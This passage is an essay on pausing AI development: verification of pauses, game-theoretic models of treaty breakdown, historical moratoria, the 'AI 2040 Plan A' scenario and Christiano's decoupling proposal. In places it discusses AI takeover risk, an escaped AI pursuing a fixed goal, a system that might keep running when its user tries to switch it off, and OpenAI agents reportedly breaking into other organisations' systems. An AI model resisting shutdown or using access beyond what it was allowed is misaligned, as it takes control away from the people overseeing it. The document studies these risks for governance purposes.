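Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring the model instead of the computation. One measurement would be its loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Laboratories would adopt common limits that take account of loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough.

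Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as extra compute, so it is a better guide than training size. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, and China is especially reluctant to give outsiders that access.

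Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit how much compute a company spends on making AI more capable, whatever method it uses. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does toward the limit, but they would exempt some safety research and some work for outside users, partly because public access spreads power and information about what AI can do. That information would help people deliberate. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities research, to keep companies from relabelling their work.

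This would cover new algorithms and reinforcement learning, but inspectors would have to judge what an experiment was for. They would also need judgment to apply the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which track how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from a satellite photograph, but they need the company's help to measure any of these things, so Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators.

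### What is hardest to detect

New ideas leave almost no physical trace. A researcher can work out a better training method with a small experiment and remember it even if she has to delete her files. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms among the main difficulties for any agreement, along with the growing ability to train a model across separate sites. Both reduce the amount of hardware that inspectors can safely ignore.

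Stolen or secretly copied models are also hard to trace because a model is a file. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest guarding models so closely that they can't leave a data centre, and then monitoring the data centre. Without that protection, inspectors might know what every declared copy was doing and still miss an undeclared one.

AI systems that do research would also make a pause harder to check. Answering a customer's question and helping to invent a better algorithm can both involve running an existing model without training anything. If a pause allowed customer use, it would be hard to prevent algorithm research without examining what people asked their AI systems to do. A party could then end the pause with much better methods than it had at the start, and would need less time to get far ahead of its rivals.

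### Who is building the tools

In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for reruns that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer has erased its memory.

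The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a red team, a group whose job is to find weaknesses, tries to defeat such tools on servers with H100 chips. A government funds the red team, which controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This matters because Amodo and Lucid both have an interest in showing that their field is worth funding. Amodo says the field also needs companies and governments to decide which claims they most want to check, since some tools can check only one claim.

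A rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, so the pilots are thousands of times smaller than the data centres that inspectors would have to monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the US military's research agency DARPA could pay for the remaining work.

Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model for cooperation. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to check compliance. AI developers could make a great deal of progress in 16 years, so it would help to start testing tools for checking a pause before a treaty exists.

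### Competition that no inspection of AI would reveal

Even perfect checks on AI could not show that rivals had stopped competing. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which were too big to hide easily. They then competed in building heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. They needed another conference in 1930 to deal with the cruisers.

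During an AI pause, Bob could move his engineers to drone factories, train thousands of new AI researchers, and build power stations for data centres he hoped to open later. Alice might see all of this and find no violation. Most of it would also have innocent uses. A power station can heat homes during the pause and run chips after it, so an inspector who confirmed that Bob had built one would not know why.

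Alice and Bob's full truce would need checks on almost everything that might make either of them stronger. They could try to avoid questions of motive by limiting totals, such as military spending or economic growth, but even totals can be hard to establish. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It did so because it had concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons cost more.

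Persuasion would be even harder to check. To find out whether Bob was using chatbots to win over Alice's citizens, inspectors might have to read private conversations, and they would still struggle to tell a sincere argument from a campaign. People who knew inspectors might be reading would also be less willing to try out unpopular ideas, which would damage the deliberation the truce was supposed to protect. A narrower rule could require AI companies to disclose when a government or political group pays them to promote a position. Auditors could check the payments without reading anyone's conversations.

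## How long a pause can last, and how it ends

Even if rivals could check on each other perfectly, a pause would have to last long enough for the deliberation they wanted, and most proposals are too short. MacAskill's convention would take a month and the 2023 open letter asked for six months, whereas the suggested lengths for deliberation range from about ten years to 10,000 years or more.

A longer pause needs a lower yearly risk of collapse to have the same chance of reaching its planned end. The table shows the highest yearly risk that would still give a pause of each length a 50% chance.

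| Planned length | Highest yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% |
| 30 years | 2.3% |
| 300 years | 0.23% |
| 10,000 years | 0.007% |

The START treaties on nuclear weapons together lasted about thirty years. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limits warships on the Great Lakes, is still in force after more than 200 years, but Britain and the United States stopped being rivals long ago.

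### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, has tried to work out year by year how a pause of several years might go. In *AI 2040* (2026), Thomas Larsen and colleagues recommend the resulting scenario, Plan A, but do not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and declare their chips to each other. All new training then stops while they negotiate the details. Training resumes under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time, and companies have to publish their research methods. In 2035, when AI systems have reached the level of the best human experts, development stops again for five years.

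The forecasters expect AI systems to do most of the safety research during the pause, inside guarded data centres. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, said that ten years would probably not be enough for human researchers to do this research alone. He thought a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast, might plausibly do it in a few years. He also expects open research to let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls the most capable AI.

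The pause is partly for deliberation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, predicts that people will debate which values AI systems should have, and whether the systems should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. It says they probably won't agree. Each country would probably choose its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and AI systems would bargain over the conflicts.

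Five years is a short time for such a debate, and most competition would continue during it. Companies would still compete for customers, the economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs. People would have to decide what they wanted while losing their jobs and, in many cases, their political loyalties, since Kokotajlo expects political factions to break up and re-form and many ideologies to wither. He thinks society will change more slowly than the economy because people will still think at their usual speed, though AI assistants could speed them up.

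Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for limiting a pause to decades at most. Treaties collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Even if inspectors found 98.5 percent of existing chips, a secret project using the rest could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. During the pause, the world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

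The forecasters put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### Why time runs out during an honest pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries would choose to keep an agreement to pause. The answer depends on breakout time, which is how long a country that broke the pause would need to gain a decisive lead. Breakout time can shrink even if nobody cheats, because factories keep making chips, so a country that starts cheating in the third year has more of them to use than it had in the first.

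In Gan's main example, both countries stop when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, and one country is six months behind. If the leader stood still, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of those remain as it gets closer.

In the example, compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. After two years of honest pausing, the follower is still as far behind in capability as before, but it could now catch up in 5.7 months.

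The two countries then play a game much like Alice and Bob's, except that they have to pay for the checks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | What each country gets if both keep to the pause, before paying for checks | 2.5 |
| *T* | What a country gets if it cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| *R* | What each country gets if both race | 1.0 |
| *S* | What a country gets if it waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |
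| *w* | Breakout time in months | 12 at the start |
| *m* | How many times a month, on average, the checks would expose a cheat | The countries choose it |
| *η* | What each country pays per unit of *m* | 27 |

The chance that cheating stays hidden for the whole breakout time is *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is about 2.718. If the checks expose it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. A country will therefore keep to the pause if

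*C* ≥ *T* × *e*^(−*mw*) + *R* × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)).

Rearranging this shows how strong the checks must be:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*.

But neither country will pay more for checks than it gains by avoiding a race. It gains *C* − *R* and pays *ηm*, so *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/*η*. A voluntary agreement is possible only while both conditions hold:

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

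In the example, the logarithm is 0.383 and the right-hand side is 1.5/27, or 0.056, so breakout time must be at least 6.9 months. A year into the pause it is 8.6 months, so *m* must be at least 0.383/8.6, or about 0.044. That lowers each country's payoff by 1.2, to 1.3, which is still better than the 1.0 it would get from racing. A year later, the agreement is no longer better for each country than racing.

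| Months into the pause | Breakout time in months | *m* needed | Cost of checks | What each country has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile just before the end of month 19. It could last until month 31.8 if checks cost half as much, but could never start if they cost twice as much.

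The checks in this example would expose only 32 percent of breakouts in time, just enough that a country should expect to lose by cheating. To expose 90 percent from the first day, each country would have to spend 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

Greater fear helped Alice and Bob, but it does not always help here. Gan also tries much higher risks, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster, so its threat to restart is not believable and does not deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4.

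The two countries can prolong the pause by making it more valuable. If they verify that the follower is doing as much safety research as the leader, *C* rises to 2.6 and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Deliberation could have a similar effect if governments valued its results highly enough and expected to lose them in a race between countries.

The weakest assumption is that a country loses something decisive as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do lasting harm. Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of checks, so the dates show how the process works but do not predict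 when a real treaty would fail.

Plan A differs from this example in several ways. It stops at a later stage of AI, for five years instead of three, and its open research would probably leave the two countries nearly level. For equal rivals, Gan's formula for the last month in which the agreement can hold is equivalent to

*D* × log₂[(2^(*Δ*/*D*) − 1)/(2^(*v*/*D*) − 1)].

Here *D* is the number of months research capacity takes to double, *Δ* is the number of months of full-speed progress a cheater needs for a decisive lead, and *v* is the shortest breakout time the agreement can survive. If *D* and *Δ* are both 12 and *v* is 6.9, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

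Plan A's stock of chips would grow more slowly by then, at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, so compute would double every 18 months and research capacity every 36. The formula then gives about 31 months, roughly half the planned pause. If checks also cost half as much, it gives 69 months, which would be enough. Both figures still assume that a cheat would need a year to get decisively ahead, and that estimate may be far too long for the late 2030s.

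### Three earlier moratoria

Governments and scientists have paused dangerous work before, though never to settle what people should value.

| | Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was expected to stop | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Biologists everywhere | Researchers with US government funding |
| What anyone checked | Instruments abroad could detect large explosions, but there were no inspections | Nothing formally | Funding agencies reviewed grants |
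| How long it held | 34 months | 7 months | 38 months |
| What ended it | The Soviet Union resumed testing | Scientists agreed on safety rules | The government adopted a new review process |

The nuclear moratorium began in November 1958, without a signed agreement, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a test ban in Geneva. France did not take part and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. The United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

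Soviet scientists had secretly prepared for months. President Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

This episode shows that armed rivals can stop something important for nearly three years without trusting each other. But they kept competing in other ways, and the American stockpile roughly tripled during the moratorium, to about 22,000 warheads. We also can't infer from this episode how long a pause could last if violations were easy to hide, because nobody could hide a large explosion in the atmosphere.

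In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked other biologists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the group feared the experiments might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous experiments.

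Berg's group had planned the Asilomar meeting from the start, so everyone could see how the pause might end. They also had little to lose by waiting, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence about how a pause would go in an industry worth trillions of dollars. Its organisers kept wider ethical questions off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left those questions open.

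In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Its advisers commissioned a risk-benefit study and an ethical analysis. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such work, but President Trump ordered a new halt in May 2025. The first pause shows that a government can hold back its own researchers for years while it studies a problem. It provides little evidence about whether a pause can restrain rivals, because scientists with other funding could carry on.

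### What happens when a pause lifts

An AI race could restart even faster than nuclear testing did, because chips and ideas would pile up during the pause like dry tinder, as Forethought puts it. Under Plan A, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 100 times as much in 2040 as in 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI-driven progress about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

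With a breakout time of two weeks, the countries in Gan's example would need checks about 14 times as strong as they would be willing to pay for. Companies would add to the risk by publishing methods that governments considered too dangerous to use, because a country that left the agreement could start using all of them at once.

Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China's forces, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy the violator's data centres, but it would lose its own.

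Forethought doubts that the injured country would go through with this. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its data centres and most of its new factories and robots. Both countries would fall back on stored chips, and China's compute would drop from about half of America's to a tenth. China might well prefer to race. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that experts might disagree about whether an AI breakout had begun, which is also a weakness of deterrence by sabotage.

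An alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let better methods raise capabilities slowly. Forethought leans towards trying this first, because countries could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. A freeze would also slow Gan's clock. But better methods can leak to secret projects, and they may produce AI systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. For a complete halt, a commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* would reduce the number of chips, so that anyone who broke the agreement would have to restart slowly.

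A change of leader could also end a pause. Americans would choose a president in 2032 and 2036, before Plan A's restart, and Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040. Even a ratified treaty gives limited protection. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after President Nixon signed it.

A sudden collapse of the pause could waste years of deliberation. Alice and Bob might be close to agreeing on how to share the future when competition resumed, and the winner could ignore their draft agreement.

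### A pause that never ends

The opposite danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. The moratorium is still in force. Lifting it would take a three-quarters majority, and many governments that had worried about whale numbers came to think that killing whales was wrong. Norway, which had formally objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

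This is a rare case in which values changed during a pause, and supporters of the ban would say the change was for the better. It also fits Hanson's warning that a pause may never end if restarting requires broad agreement.

An AI pause could become permanent in the same way, and a pause that nobody could end would itself be a form of lock-in. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Astral Codex Ten supports waiting until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems say they need that long, but also raises the concern that blocking technological progress can trap a civilisation in pessimism and zero-sum thinking.

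Negotiators could guard against this by making the pause expire unless its members renewed it. But every renewal would give members a chance to leave. If a pause had to be renewed every five years, with a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it would have about a 14 percent chance of lasting a century. Companies that expected it to lapse would also hire staff and order chips in advance, which would make the rush worse.

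### Deciding when to restart

Writers have proposed several conditions for ending a pause, and some are much easier to judge than others.

| Condition | Who could judge it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date has passed | Anyone | People may not be ready |
| AI systems pass a safety test | Auditors or regulators | The test may miss hidden dangers |
| Governments are confident that AI is aligned | Governments, with advice from AI systems | They may have to trust the systems they are judging |
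| Scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists and voters | Countries may measure support differently |
| People know what they want | Nobody obvious | There is no agreed test |

Scher and colleagues would maintain their halt until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project also sympathises with a complete halt, but thinks it would plausibly collapse within ten years or so. It thinks the best version would give the world several years to plan before development resumes.

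Somebody would still have to decide when the plan was good enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. American regulators think this is too dangerous and Chinese regulators disagree, so the US president calls Xi, and they threaten each other until they reach a deal. The critic doubts that countries would put their economies at each other's mercy without better rules. One of Plan A's authors replied that muddling through would still be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

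Disputes about values would be even harder to settle. If Alice says humanity now knows what it wants and Bob says it needs another ten years, no test can show who is right. Alice may want to resume competing because she is ahead, and Bob may want to wait because he hopes to catch up, but both may also be sincere. A neutral judge would need some idea of what good values look like, but that is the question Alice and Bob paused to consider.

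More thinking might not bring societies to a natural stopping point. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, some participants wanted AI to be guided by what people would want if they could think for much longer, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. One participant described a common objection that a person who had thought for a thousand years might become so strange that people today would not accept that person's wishes as their own.

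Another participant worried that religious believers would tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that others would do the same to prove their loyalty. If this happened during a pause, some people would settle their values before the debate was over, and a longer pause would not bring their values closer to anyone else's.

It would be easier to check whether people had completed an agreed process. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board made up mostly of residents with no background in biology. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council accepted this advice, and the pause ended after about seven months.

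The board had to decide only whether one kind of research was safe enough for one city. A treaty could require a similar process on a larger scale, such as two rounds of citizens' assemblies in every member country, held five years apart and followed by a vote. Observers could confirm that the assemblies met and the votes took place, but they would find it much harder to tell whether people felt free to disagree, especially in a country that punishes dissent.

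## Letting AI systems compete while people deliberate

People who deliberate during a pause have to finish before competition resumes. Decoupling, Christiano's alternative to a pause, would remove that deadline. AI systems would carry on the competition for Alice and Bob, who could take as long as they liked to work out what they want.

### How it would work

Alice would start by handing her savings to an AI system and asking it to make money, keep her safe and leave her in charge of the proceeds. She would not tell it what the proceeds were for, because she would not know yet. The system would invest, buy chips and land, guard her property, and bargain with Bob's system, which would be doing the same for him. It would gather what Christiano calls "flexible influence", meaning money, equipment, alliances and anything else useful for almost any goal.

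Meanwhile, Alice would read, argue with friends, change her mind, and perhaps raise children who continued the discussion. Once she was confident about what she wanted, she would tell the system how to use what it had gathered. Christiano expected people in her position to live recognisable lives for a long time, with less hunger and illness but without rushing to redesign their minds. People would decide what purposes the AI systems served, even though the systems might be doing incomprehensible things elsewhere.

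People can already do a little of this. A founder may spend twenty years building a company and then choose which charities should get the money. But those years will have changed her, so the competition still affects her choice. With good enough AI, her own work would add so little that she could stay out of the competition from the start.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Alice's system also has to keep up with rivals whose goals are already settled. Suppose an AI system has escaped human control and works only to make paperclips, a standard example of a pointless goal. It can put all its resources into winning while Alice is still working out what she values.

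Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, described what would have to be true for people to compete successfully with AI systems. For any plan an AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources must have an equivalent plan that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

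Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and the escaped system controls 1 percent. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1 percent. If each group does as well as the system, all 100 parties end up with equal influence, and people keep their 99 percent.

But even a small disadvantage would add up. The table shows the escaped system's share of all resources in three cases. In the first, both sides grow equally fast. In the second, people's resources double every 12 months and the system's every 10 months. In the third, both earn the same return, but people use up a tenth of their resources each year on living well.

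| Years of deliberation | Equal growth | Slower growth for people | People spend a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% | 8% |
| 40 | 1% | 72% | 41% |

Neither disadvantage matters much over five years, but either could deprive people of a large part of the future over forty. The assumption therefore has to hold most exactly for the long deliberation that decoupling would make possible.

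Christiano listed eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that people might learn to build very capable AI systems without learning to make them do what people intend. The paperclip maker could then use AI to gain influence, but people could not.

Other failures would remain even if people solved that problem. Institutions and AI systems may serve some goals, such as profit, better than others because anyone can measure progress towards them. A party that does not mind destroying the world can also take risks that a careful party cannot, and it can use threats to gain resources. If a group with 1 percent of the resources credibly threatens to ruin everything unless it gets half, those who hold the other 99 percent gain nothing by making the same threat.

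A commenter on the essay compared the assumption to a duel in which the slower cowboy plans to copy the faster one's strategy, which turns out to be shooting first. Another replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good plan exists, so nobody has to wait and imitate. This is right, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's worry. If a small group could kill everyone else in a surprise attack, owning 99 percent of the world's resources would not save people who had no defence against it.

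### Three things that have to go right

Alice first needs an AI system that reliably follows her intentions, but in 2026 nobody could guarantee that a system would do so. In September, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement he called alignment "a difficult technical problem". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might soon improve so quickly that people would permanently lose control of it. He did not think that OpenAI or the industry as a whole was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

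This is one expert's judgement, and he describes his forecasts of how soon AI could automate AI research as extremely uncertain. But he led alignment research at OpenAI for four years and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. OpenAI's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and a society would not want that behaviour from a system in charge of its defence.

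Better alignment might not be enough. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who wrote it, warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a problem for decoupling because Alice needs a system about as capable as her rivals' systems. If competition makes all these systems far more capable than she is, she can no longer tell whether hers still serves her. Shared limits could prevent this, but they would require the sort of agreement that decoupling was meant to avoid.

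Wei Dai raised a related problem in 2019. He argued that an AI system that respects the intentions of its user, Alice, will also defer to her mistakes, so it will lose to a system that pursues a fixed goal with superhuman skill. For example, she might veto a brilliant plan because she cannot follow it. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind. Alice would tell her system to make money and make sure she stayed in control of it, rather than tell it to start a car company. The system would interpret "in control" as she would if she understood the situation.

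Dai then worried that if the system predicted that Alice would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might do so even when she tried to switch it off. Christiano answered that her wish to be able to correct the system is one of the wishes it must respect, and that a system that understood people well should be right about this on average. Several commenters found his position unclear. A system that interprets Alice's wishes freely can compete better, but it also does more of her deliberation for her.

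The second requirement is to keep Alice safe, since she is easier to harm than her money. She needs food, clean air and a working immune system. A rival with no people to protect could release an engineered plague or ruin farmland, and Alice could not threaten it in the same way. Christiano considered storing people somewhere safe and reviving them later, but he thought most people would hate this and that it would almost certainly be unnecessary. They also could not deliberate while stored.

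Finally, Alice's resources must not depend on how she deliberates. This gives up competition's check on error, and it is also hard to arrange because she may reach conclusions that affect the contest itself. Suppose she decides after five years that AI systems can suffer and deserve rest and pay. If she acts on this, her system will fall behind Bob's, and Bob will have gained an advantage by never considering the question. If she waits until the contest is over, she will spend years doing what she believes is wrong.

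### How competition gets back in

Christiano's biggest worry about this arrangement was persuasion. If Alice's system does whatever she wants, Bob can change what she wants instead of defeating the system. Christiano also imagined that it might be easier to persuade people to adopt a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than a subtle one. People with subtle values could not copy that strategy. He did not think alignment would solve the problem.

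He suggested two partial remedies. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, and meet again when they were ready. Or they could agree not to manipulate each other or race to become smarter, and whole communities could adopt similar rules. He thought they might need to make such agreements before suspicion grew.

Separated parties would lose each other's experience and criticism. They might also find it hard to reunite, since either could have decided in the meantime to treat the other as an enemy. Christiano mentioned that they could share detailed records of what had happened to them while apart, or each join a new community whose origins both trusted. A commenter imagined a world in which small groups of friends still reason well together but distrust outsiders too much to pass on what they learn. Christiano expected the process to be "messy" and doubted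 that anyone could fully separate deliberation from competition here.

Rules against manipulation would require a definition of it, and Dai complained in 2021 that almost nobody was working on this. Christiano agreed that the subject was neglected. He guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the effort that alignment did, though he rated the two as comparably important.

As Dai noted, people also talk partly to win status, allies and partners. An AI system can earn money for Alice, but it cannot easily impress her friends for her. People would therefore still compete for status and relationships within the deliberation.

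A second problem, as another commenter noted, is that in a strange enough situation Alice may not know what she intends, and her system cannot work it out for her. Suppose Bob's system offers to merge with hers into one that serves them both permanently. Her system cannot answer without knowing how much she values independence, which is one of the things she is still thinking about.

Such questions would probably become more frequent as technology advanced. If her system makes 10,000 important decisions a day and needs her help with one in a thousand, she has ten questions to answer each day. If the number of decisions then grows tenfold every year, she will have 1,000 questions a day after two years and no time for anything else.

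The balance of power would also keep shifting while Alice and Bob talked. This would be a bigger problem under decoupling than under a pause, because their systems would be competing as fast as they could. Christiano suggested that the two should not look at the result, and he also offered two stranger ideas. Long after the contest, the winner could divide the resources according to a detailed prediction of what the two would have agreed to before they knew who had won. Or, if Alice won, she could simulate a world in which Bob had won, to see how he would have treated her. If she did this carefully enough, she could not be sure whether she was the real winner or part of Bob's simulation, so she would have a reason to be generous. Both ideas need technology that does not exist and a winner who wants to be fair.

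### Who loses by it

Christiano expected decoupling to meet political opposition. Limits on persuasion would hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising and people whose views sound best in a shouting match, and they could use those advantages now to prevent any limits. Someone who only wants life from Earth to fill the universe may prefer unrestrained competition, since it tends to lead to that outcome. People who wanted a pause might also oppose people who wanted decoupling, because the two policies would help different parties.

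He said less about people who start with little. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, influence stays in proportion to resources, so decoupling would at best preserve the initial distribution. According to the World Inequality Lab's 2022 report, the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth. They can now also sell their labour, go on strike, and in many countries vote. If AI took over most work, that 2 percent might be nearly all they had to compete with. Everyone could still deliberate freely, but most people's conclusions might make little difference. A pause on AI would preserve the value of their labour for as long as it lasted.

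### Agreements made before anyone has won

Some of these problems would shrink if the parties promised, before they knew the outcome, to treat each other decently afterwards. The pact could be as simple as requiring the winner to leave the loser a tenth of everything.

In the earlier example, where the value of a share is its square root, competing at even odds was worth 0.5 to each side and an equal split was worth 0.71. The pact is worth half of √0.9 plus half of √0.1, or 0.63, so it provides almost two-thirds of the gain that an equal split offers over competing. It also stays available for longer, because Alice would sign it with up to an 86 percent chance of winning, compared with 71 percent for an equal split. The two sides could agree on it quickly and leave everything else for later.

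It is hard to make the winner keep the promise. Alice and Bob might build their AI systems so that neither could break it, but Christiano was also inclined to restrict some such binding commitments because he feared lock-in. A modest guarantee for the loser carries less risk of lock-in than a detailed settlement because it leaves most decisions open.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, applies the idea to companies. Each would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The promise costs little today because no company is sure of earning such profits. But if a company later earned a noticeable fraction of the world's income, the promise would be hard to enforce in court. The payments would also share money without necessarily sharing control over AI.

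Two governments could negotiate before either deployed a decisive AI system. They might first agree that nobody would use it until they had evidence that it was aligned, and then list the permitted uses. Medical research and clean energy would be easy to include. Physics would be harder because it can lead to new weapons, and preventing global catastrophes would be harder because it might involve watching other countries. To make the agreement credible, they could design the system to run only with both governments' permission, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Negotiating early would let them do a small part of the deliberation about values while both sides still had bargaining power.

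### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race without time for safety. A typical trigger for the commitment would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and case-by-case agreements would settle the details.

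OpenAI's promise would have removed one competitor at the most dangerous moment, whether or not anyone else made the same promise. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success, and nobody outside could have held it to these judgements. The promise also would not have given the public more say, because it would have strengthened the leading project and left people relying on that project's goodwill.

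It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published on April 26, leaves it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the charter containing the promise was still on the company's website in August. The new list commits OpenAI to being open about when, how and why its principles change, but it does not mention this change. A rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

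The new principles also have a different aim from the charter. Euronews quotes Altman as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring". He wants as many people as possible to have powerful AI, whereas the charter would have had OpenAI assist a single project. Wide access is closer to what decoupling requires, because people need to have AI systems before they can delegate to them.

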